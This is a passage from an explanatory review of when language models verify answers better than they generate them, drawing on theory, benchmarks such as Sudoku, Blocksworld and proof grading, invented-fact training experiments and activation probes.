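Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a result that seems to point the other way. In their model a language is just an infinite set of strings, and the algorithm has a list of candidate languages, which may itself be infinite. An adversary secretly picks one of them and presents its strings one at a time, so that each string appears sooner or later. The algorithm never sees a labeled error and gets no feedback. It can face either of two tasks:

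- **Identification:** after each string, name the language. The algorithm succeeds if from some point on it always names the right one.
- **Generation:** after each string, produce a new one. The algorithm succeeds if from some point on every string it produces is in the language and the adversary has not yet shown it.

Their example uses whole numbers in place of strings. Each candidate language is a sequence of equally spaced numbers that either starts somewhere and goes up forever or continues forever in both directions. After seeing 6 and 10, the algorithm can safely produce 14, 18, 22 and so on, because every candidate that contains 6 and 10 also contains these. It doesn't need to know whether the true step is 4, 2 or 1, or where the sequence starts.

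Identification is impossible here. The adversary can count up from −1 until the algorithm guesses "all numbers from −1 up". It then presents −2 and continues upward until the guess becomes "all numbers from −2 up", and so on. If the algorithm fails to make one of these guesses, the adversary keeps counting up and the algorithm is wrong forever. If it makes every one, the adversary eventually presents every whole number, and the algorithm never settles on the right answer.

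Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list of candidate languages, while earlier work by Gold and Angluin showed that identification is impossible for most interesting lists. The obvious method is to generate from the first language on the list that fits the examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that this can get stuck on a language that is too large, because no valid example will ever contradict it. The method that works looks for languages that fit the examples and are contained in every earlier language on the list that fits. After finitely many examples, the true language is permanently one of these, and any later ones on the list are contained in it. The algorithm looks further down the list at each step and generates from the last such language it has found, so its strings are eventually all valid, even though it never identifies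 the true language.

The drawback is that it may produce only a small part of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a newer algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of the target language in the long run, which is the best possible guarantee.

Identifying a language requires much more than judging one string, so this doesn't show that verification is harder than generation. A verifier that rejects each string until the adversary presents it will eventually be right about any single string, which meets the same "eventually" standard. But it is useless in practice, because it rejects every valid string it hasn't seen yet.

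Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a problem closer to verification in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector is given valid examples and has to decide whether everything a model can output is valid. They prove that this is possible exactly when identification is. To identify a language with such a detector, an algorithm treats each candidate language as if it were a model's output. It discards the candidates that lack some of the examples and uses the detector to find the ones that contain invalid items. If the detector is also given errors labeled as errors, the task becomes possible for every list of candidates, because the detector only has to wait for a labeled error that the model can produce.

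This also explains why Kalai and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's. A calibrated model has to spread its probability much as the training data does, including over facts it could not learn. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can instead output only the strings best supported by the evidence and leave out the rest of the language.

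## Which tasks language models check better than they solve

An easy check helps a model only if the model can carry it out (premise 2). Researchers have tested whether models can do this on puzzles, exam questions, programs and mathematical proofs, and the results vary widely by task.

### Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues compared 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check, with trivia questions, for which no such check seems to exist. In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a finished grid means looking at these twelve groups of four numbers and confirming that the numbers given at the start haven't changed. The trivia came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers.

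The table shows results for four sizes of the base model Qwen-2, in billions of parameters. The gaps are generation-verification gaps in percentage points. Those for trivia come from the better of two filters.

| Qwen-2 model | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 | 6.51% | −0.05 |
| 1.5B | 0.62% | +0.04 | 13.87% | +0.04 |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 | 29.09% | +0.79 |
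| 72B | 8.82% | +16.99 | 41.45% | +0.28 |

Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's Sudoku accuracy, to about 26%, but about three-quarters of the accepted grids were still wrong. If all the puzzles were equally hard, this would mean the verifier was 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. A verifier that selective would have raised the 7B model's accuracy by about five points. The 7B model gained nothing, so the scarcity of correct grids can't fully explain why it didn't improve. In other model families too, only the largest models, such as Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, gained much.

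Song and colleagues found this surprising because most of their models did gain on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems where checking should in theory have less of an advantage over solving. They suggest that most models were trained on examples of people checking arithmetic but not Sudokus. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Complexity theory is also a poor guide to puzzles this small, because a computer could try all 288 valid completed 4×4 grids.

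Their explanation for the trivia result is that a model can answer only if it learned the fact in training, and that judging an answer requires the same fact. The near-zero gaps fit this explanation, though Natural Questions may be a misleading test of factual knowledge in general. The models also reasoned in words before judging a Sudoku, whereas the trivia figures come from the probability they gave the label "Correct".

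### Nine benchmarks and a shortcut for matrices

Lu and colleagues compared more tasks, testing 37 models on nine benchmarks. Verifier gains were larger on four of the benchmarks: 3-SAT, Sudoku, GSM8K and AIME, a competition for American high-school students. They were smaller on GPQA, on two groups of subjects from the exam collection MMLU, and on CSQA, which tests common sense. The same four benchmarks had the larger gains whether models judged their own answers, those of related models or those of unrelated ones, but the gains from judging their own answers were small on every benchmark.

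Lu and colleagues give the same explanation as Song and colleagues, that judging an answer about chemistry or law takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Lu and colleagues noticed the two groups of tasks only after seeing their results, so the explanation still needs a test on new tasks.

A gain in accuracy from using a verifier on GSM8K or AIME doesn't prove that checking is easier than solving, because the verifier may get that gain by solving the problem again. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over four wrong answers. A verifier that ignores the proposed answer, solves the problem afresh with the same chances and accepts only a match will accept 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. As a result, 90% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 30 points over the solver. If the errors all land on the same wrong answer, the gain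 falls to 9 points. If that wrong answer is more common than the right one, the gain is negative.

The ninth benchmark was matrix multiplication, and Lu and colleagues write that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut of the kind that Sudoku has. In fact there is a well-known one, Freivalds' check. To test whether A × B = C, pick a random column of zeros and ones, r. Multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If they differ, C is wrong. For example:

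- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Someone claims that C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50.
- With r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). But C times r is (41, 94), so the check catches the error.
- With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and the check misses it.

A wrong matrix product passes one round of the check at most half the time, and ten rounds at most once in 1,024. For two 100×100 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, while ten rounds of the check take at most 300,000. For very small matrices, the check saves no work. It also helps only if the model uses it. A model that multiplies the matrices again does as much work as the solver and can repeat the solver's mistakes.

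### GPT-4 against a program that never errs

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on tasks for which a short program can check any solution perfectly:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph coloring:** color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color, using a limited number of colors.
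- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks as required.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of planning problem with the names disguised, so that an action might be called "succumb" and a condition "pain".

GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it accepted the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise it tried again, with its criticism and all earlier attempts included in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, the program judged the solutions instead. The table gives the share of 100 problems that each method solved.

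| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges its own attempts | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program judges, reports only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| 15 separate attempts, program picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 15 separate attempts, majority vote | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

The program's verdicts helped on every task tested, but GPT-4's own verdicts helped only on Blocksworld. Most of the program's benefit came from identifying correct answers, since asking GPT-4 the same question 15 times worked about as well as telling it about each failure. Blocksworld was an exception, with success rising from 60% to 87% when the program also named the first faulty move.

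A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts explains much of the table. On Blocksworld it accepted 85% of right plans and 19% of wrong ones. On graph coloring it accepted 4% of right solutions and 7% of wrong ones, which is slightly worse than chance, even though checking a solution only requires comparing the two colors at each connection. Its critiques often mentioned connections that didn't exist. On Mystery Blocksworld it accepted 3% of right plans and 0.5% of wrong ones. Those verdicts carry some information, but a verifier that rejects nearly every plan uses up the available rounds.

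Game of 24 fits less well. GPT-4 accepted 79% of right expressions and 10% of wrong ones. For a solver that is right 5% of the time, Iyengar's formula predicts about 26% success within 15 independent attempts, far above the 3% that Stechly and colleagues observed. One likely reason is that the acceptance rates were measured on 1,000 puzzles, while the main experiment used a hundred of the hardest. Another is that GPT-4 saw its earlier failures and its own, often mistaken, criticism when it tried again, so its attempts were not independent. It also sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and rejected it anyway.

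Stechly and colleagues argue that computational complexity should hardly affect a language model's performance if the model does something closer to retrieving approximate matches from its training data. Their best evidence comes from the two versions of Blocksworld. A program does the same work to check a plan in both, yet GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans with the original names and only 3% with the changed names. Part of the drop may come from the misleading words, since the model has to ignore what "pain" usually means, but the check still became much harder for GPT-4 without becoming computationally harder. These results are for GPT-4, which did not write the long chains of thought of later reasoning models. A model that works through every connection could do much better on graph coloring.

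### Judging one candidate and listing them all

Models also write answer keys and tests that other systems use to judge answers, so the model has to generate the standard itself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models judge individual answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones.

In their simplest experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a model 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged each word separately or listed every word that fit. The researchers scored both tasks by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted words that fit the rule and the share of fitting words that the model accepted. A perfect score is 1.

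| Model | Judging each word | Listing all words that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The prompt contained all the words, so the models didn't have to recall anything. Reasoning probably closes most of the gap because it lets a model go through the words one at a time before writing the list. Having the model write the rule as a line of code, which a computer then applied, worked even for small models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.999 this way, better than with its own judgments.

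A model has no such rule to copy when it writes tests for a program from a prose description. Four Qwen2.5 models judged programs fairly well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, but their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. In a closer look at the 14B model, 70% of its suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution, usually because the model chose a sensible input but worked out the wrong output for it. Turning on reasoning raised the F1 of Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, which was still below its score for judging programs. It did not improve the F1 of GPT-5.1's suites.

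Models are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of synonyms to correct. The model removed 71% of the wrong words they had added but restored only 10% of the right words they had deleted. It could check each word already in the list, but it had to come up with a missing word before it could restore it. Confirming that a program has no security holes is hard for the same reason.

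In contrast, Konstantinou and colleagues found that models were better at writing test oracles, the statements of what a program should output, than at telling which oracles are correct. Chen and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results because Konstantinou and colleagues asked for a single statement instead of a complete set. A model that has to write only one statement can choose an easy one, just as a model asked for a program that halts can write a simple one. The result also depends on how statements are scored. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) describes a generation test that counts a statement as correct if it passes when run on the program under test, so a statement that describes buggy behavior can also pass. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models tend to describe what a program does instead of what it should do.

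### Formal proofs and proofs in prose

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules, so a model that writes such a proof doesn't need to judge it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original. In an ordinary prose proof, mathematicians skip steps they consider obvious, so the reader also has to decide whether each skipped step hides a mistake.

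The best models of 2025 graded prose proofs written by language models about as accurately as humans did. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave the right verdict 89.3% of the time and human judges 90.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Older models were somewhat less accurate, at 83.1% for OpenAI's o3 and 80.9% for DeepSeek's R1.

That level of accuracy is less useful on problems that solvers rarely get right. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, although all 48 contained critical errors. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts fixed this. Suppose a tenth of proofs are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones.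 Then 40% of the accepted proofs are correct, up from 10% of all proofs. This verifier gain of 30 points is excellent for a solver that can keep trying, but most of the accepted proofs are still wrong.

Experts found a similar problem in research-level mathematics when they reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted for *LemmaBench* (2026). They confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs, depending on the model. The judge also rejected some proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would have considered insignificant.

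A reference solution makes grading easier. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof along with each candidate from IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded answers to olympiad problems. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5% of the time, while a judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much to run, did at least as well, at 87.5%. Without reference solutions, Naik and colleagues had found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than the best models. Grayzel suggests that a reference leaves the judge less to work out itself.

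Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, producing 48 proofs with grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with the human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Many models also graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, even with the reference.

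The results differ from GPT-5's near-human result in 2025 partly because grading a proof from 0 to 7 is harder than marking it pass or fail. The errors were also subtler because the researchers deliberately hid them in otherwise correct proofs. But the drop without a reference suggests that judging a difficult prose proof involves much of the work of solving the problem. Most of these results come from general-purpose models, but developers can train models specifically to grade proofs.

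### Task features that favor checking

Four features help explain which tasks models check better than they solve. It isn't clear how much each contributes, because only the two versions of Blocksworld come close to differing in just one.

| Feature | Task that has it | Task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A short certificate: the answer contains everything the check needs | A finished Sudoku grid, which Qwen-2 72B judged well enough to triple its accuracy | Confirming that a list of synonyms is complete |
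| Local constraints: the verifier can check each part separately | A formal proof, or a graph coloring, though GPT-4 failed to check the latter | A prose proof with skipped steps and no reference solution |
| A procedure seen in training | School arithmetic, where most of Song and colleagues' models gained | Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected nearly every right plan |
| No need for the missing knowledge itself | 3-SAT, where the question states all the conditions | Natural Questions, where filtering added less than one point |

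## Facts a model recognizes but does not produce

Song and colleagues explained their near-zero gap on trivia by arguing that judging a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. If so, a model that learns a new fact should gain both abilities together. Davidson and colleagues tested this fairly directly by teaching models made-up facts, which let them control how often each model had seen each fact.

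### Invented facts

The researchers used a language model to write 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Ten sentences stated each fact in different words. The researchers trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training text contained no questions. After each pass through the text, they asked the models to name the cure, to judge whether Hoibalbali is the cure, and to judge false pairings such as Hoibalbali and malaria.

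All eight models learned to verify the cure before they learned to generate it. For a while, a model could judge whether a cure was correct at well above chance but could almost never name the cure itself. This gap closed with more training, and sooner in the larger models, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which developers use to monitor learning, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

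The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to name the invented answers. Their ability to judge those answers declined slowly and then leveled off, at a higher point in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In another experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give the fact a different answer. The models then named the new answer and almost never named the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. The new sentences contain no indication that the old answer is wrong. Real updates often lack one too. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may never mention the previous one.

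These results would make sense if verification needs only a weak association between question and answer, while generation needs one stronger than that of any competing answer. The false pairings may also have been fairly easy to reject. The examples the researchers describe present an invented drug as a cure for a real disease, so a model could reject Hoibalbali using only what it has learned about malaria treatment. Rejecting a second invented drug for Blue Striped Axzazari would be a harder test.

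### Stock prices, game scores, lottery numbers and charts

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models were trained on, so they used facts that the web covers to different degrees. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 stock index (high coverage), scores of NBA basketball games (medium) and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers (low), all from 2002 to 2024. They also asked the models to judge true values and slightly altered ones. The altered index values were within 2% of the true ones, and the altered game scores were off by one to ten points.

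The models showed the same stages as in the experiments with invented facts. For the oldest and least covered events, they could neither produce nor judge the answer. For later ones they could only judge it, and for the most recent ones they could do both. Stock prices reached the last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. The year of an event only roughly indicates how often it appeared in a model's training data, but the stages came in the order expected from the controlled experiments.

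Some verdicts depended little on memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002 after reasoning that statements in prompts like this one often match the dataset they come from. It rejected another set on the grounds that the prompt might be a test for made-up answers.

The researchers tested for the effect of outdated answers using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had held that rank in a nearby week instead. The odds that a model would reject the claim were about 40% lower than for a random song from the top ten, and the effect was largest for songs that had held the rank the week before or after. For GPT 5.4, the effect was stronger for songs from earlier weeks, as expected if old answers linger. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was about equally strong in both directions,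 which looks more like confusion about dates.

### Two people who disagree about a score

Suppose Alice and Bob remember different final scores for the same 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. For games from that period, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If Alice and Bob ask for the score, they get Alice's answer half the time, and otherwise a wrong score that probably matches neither of theirs. If they ask the model to judge both of their scores, there are four possible outcomes:

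| Alice's true score | Bob's false score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |

If the two verdicts are independent, multiplying their rates gives a 70% chance that the model clearly favors Alice and a 2.4% chance that it clearly favors Bob. They may not be independent, because both depend on the model's recall of the same game. Without that assumption, the chance is between 68% and 80% for Alice and between zero and 12% for Bob.

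So the two of them should ask the model to judge both scores. But comparing 70% with 50% makes verification look better than it is, because random guessing would also pick Alice half the time. A model may also need less knowledge to judge a score than to produce one. If it remembers only which team won, it can reject any score that has the other team winning.

Alice and Bob might also ask different models. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate overall, but when the two disagreed about a true statement, GPT 5.4 was right about a third of the time. The models can also agree and both be wrong. On stock prices, they both rejected the same true value 2.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and both accepted the same false value 3.3 times as often.

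### Smaller models and more reasoning

Developers often make a smaller model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Davidson and colleagues found a wider gap in the distilled models. The gap here is balanced accuracy minus the share of answers produced correctly. The table shows averages over stock prices, game scores and lottery numbers. The largest model in each family is listed first and is the only one not distilled.

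| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts true answers | Rejects false answers | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 28 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 33 points |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 39 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 31 points |

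The wider gap doesn't mean that the small models have a lot of knowledge they can't express. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap in the table, but its verdicts are less accurate than a coin flip. It accepts 71% of false answers and only 49% of true ones. Its gap is wide because it produces no correct answers. This is partly because it often declines to answer, whereas it never declines to judge. From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Flash Lite, the share of correct answers falls from 65% to 36%, and the verdicts' margin over a coin flip falls from 33 points to 17. Both drop by about half, so by this measure distillation hurts the two abilities about equally.

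More reasoning did not close the gap. When GPT 5.4's effort setting was raised from low to medium, it still produced 45% of the answers, and its balanced accuracy rose only from 73% to 75%. It accepted more true statements (90%) but rejected fewer false ones (61%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's results barely changed.

Reasoning helped much more in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it, without reasoning, after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not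 known without it.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of reasoning. They also tested different kinds of facts. Thinking about a band's early years might help a model recall where the band first played, but few related thoughts would lead it to a closing price. Part of the difference between encoded and known facts also comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly.

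Calderon and colleagues also found that models have more trouble recalling a fact when the question reverses the order of the text that states it, but no more trouble recognizing it. For example, if Wikipedia says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, models are more likely to answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played than when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when it was reversed. With multiple-choice questions, the reversed version was no harder for any of the 13 models. Guessing can't explain this, since a guess is as likely to be right in either direction.

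### Why the gap nearly vanished on trivia

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions because the models had seen those facts often enough to generate them about as well as they could recognize them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. Most of the questions may be about either very familiar facts or facts the model never learned, and neither kind would produce a gap.

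Who supplies the wrong answers also matters. Song and colleagues had the model judge its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues wrote the false ones. In the NBA example, if GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as readily as the researchers' false ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But it considers its own wrong scores likely, and if it accepted three-quarters of them, filtering would add less than two percentage points.

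The measures also differ. A model that knows nothing about a topic and judges answers by flipping a coin has a 50-point gap by Davidson and colleagues' measure, but it gains nothing from filtering.

The two results are therefore compatible. A user who already has a candidate answer can benefit from a model's ability to recognize answers it does not produce, even if that ability is of little use to a model checking its own work. Davidson and colleagues did not test how much the same models would gain from filtering their own answers to these questions, so the size of that gain is unknown.

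### Looking for the answer inside the network

Other researchers look for recognition in a model's activations instead of its replies. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers record them for many right and wrong answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes on LLaMA models and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They reported a 40% difference between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers, which they described as a gap between knowing and telling. Lucky guesses also inflate the probe's score here.

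*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having a probe choose among 30 answers that a model had sampled for the same question. The models tested were versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probe's signal was strongest at the words containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Choosing by the probe was more accurate than taking the model's most common answer. The gain in accuracy was small where the model was usually right, but reached 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question where the model was usually wrong or had no clear favorite. A probe trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the model's output probabilities on another, so there doesn't seem to be a single truth signal that a probe could use for any question.

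Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a precise definition. For each question, they take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and compute the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs with the right answer scored higher / all pairs

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model produces the answer or its P(True), or internal, such as the output of a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one, by a statistically significant margin. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't get a high K just by detecting which questions are hard.

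They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave these scores:

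| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The six answers form eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. So asking the model for a verdict reveals more than its answers do, and the probe reveals more still. But ranking answers is easier than verifying them. The probe gives even the best answer a probability below one half, so it would reject all six if it were used to classify each one as right or wrong.

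Across all questions, K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score for every model and every type of question.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in the samples. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the model had less than a 1% probability of producing the true answer. "Volvo Buses" is one correct answer that never appeared in the samples.

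A judge can only choose among the answers a model generates, which limits how much a better judge can help. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, the same probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

### Does the probe find knowledge or add it?

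A probe learns from labeled examples, so it may have learned to do something that the model itself can't do. Hewitt and Liang raised this objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where they studied probes for grammar. Activations preserve most of the information in the text, and a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn almost any task from them. They proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, called selectivity:

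selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe reaches 85% on the real task and 80% on random labels, most of its success may come from its own capacity to learn. If it reaches only 50% on random labels, the activations probably contain the property in a form that is easy to read. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the activations lack the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, this shows only that the property isn't available in linear form where the researchers looked.

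Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations and so has little room to learn facts of its own. They trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test, so it could not have learned from its training data who makes the Volvo B58. For questions about marriages, they made sure that nobody in a training question was the answer to a test question. Halving the number of training questions made almost no difference.

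These precautions make it unlikely that the probe supplied the facts. But the probe still had an advantage, because it learned to judge this kind of question from thousands of labeled answers, while P(True) came from a prompt with no examples. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes a fairer comparison with an older model, GPT2-XL. Probes were more accurate than prompts. But after the researchers trained the model itself on true question-and-answer pairs, it was 6.9% and 4.0% more accurate than the probe on two datasets, and 1.7% less accurate on a third. So part of the difference between probes and prompts comes from training.

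A probe may also detect something other than the fact. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that in 12 models, part of the truthfulness signal depends on information flowing from the question and part comes from the generated answer alone. A probe that relies on the answer alone might be detecting that the answer looks like a typical mistake.

Even if a model's activations contain the information, the model may not be able to use it. Li and colleagues addressed this by shifting the activations, while the model was writing, in directions learned from true and false answers. On TruthfulQA, this raised the share of truthful answers by Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The result shows that the shift affected what the model wrote, which a probe alone can't show. But the researchers also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. A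 model can become more truthful by declining to answer, so the increase doesn't measure how many hidden facts the model began to state.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue, instead of using a probe. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors in English. But the token is also a hint. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris after learning that the name starts with P.

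To separate the effect of the hint from the model's knowledge, Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models a wrong first token, such as the L of London, that fit the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model as the correct one. A model that didn't know the answer should be equally confident when continuing from either token. The models were more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This result is weaker than the perfect rankings in *Inside-Out*, but it involves no training on labeled answers.

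Trying different first characters did not enable the models to find the answer on their own. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and pick the continuation it was most confident in. For about two-thirds of the questions, one of the candidates was right, but the model usually remained more confident in its original wrong answer.

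## Answers a model produces but does not recognize

Models also reject correct answers that they produced. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a Claude model that made up a question about a family reunion, where a stranger says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." The model answered that the two are third cousins. This is right, because each is a great-grandchild of one of the brothers. When asked in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct, the model said it was not.

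Some researchers conclude from failures like this that models can produce good answers without understanding them.

### Better than people at writing, worse at choosing

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that people usually have to understand something before they can produce expert work. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, told Science News for *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that for people understanding is "a prerequisite". Training rewards a model directly for reproducing expert text, but rewards understanding only where that helps. The hypothesis is:

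if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is how well someone generates answers on task t, u is how well they understand such answers, and ε is a reasonably large margin. Under the hypothesis, a person who generates answers as well as the model will judge them clearly better than the model. Davidson and colleagues describe the paradox as the reverse of the usual gap, but the hypothesis only compares models with people, so a model can fit the hypothesis and still judge answers better than it produces them.

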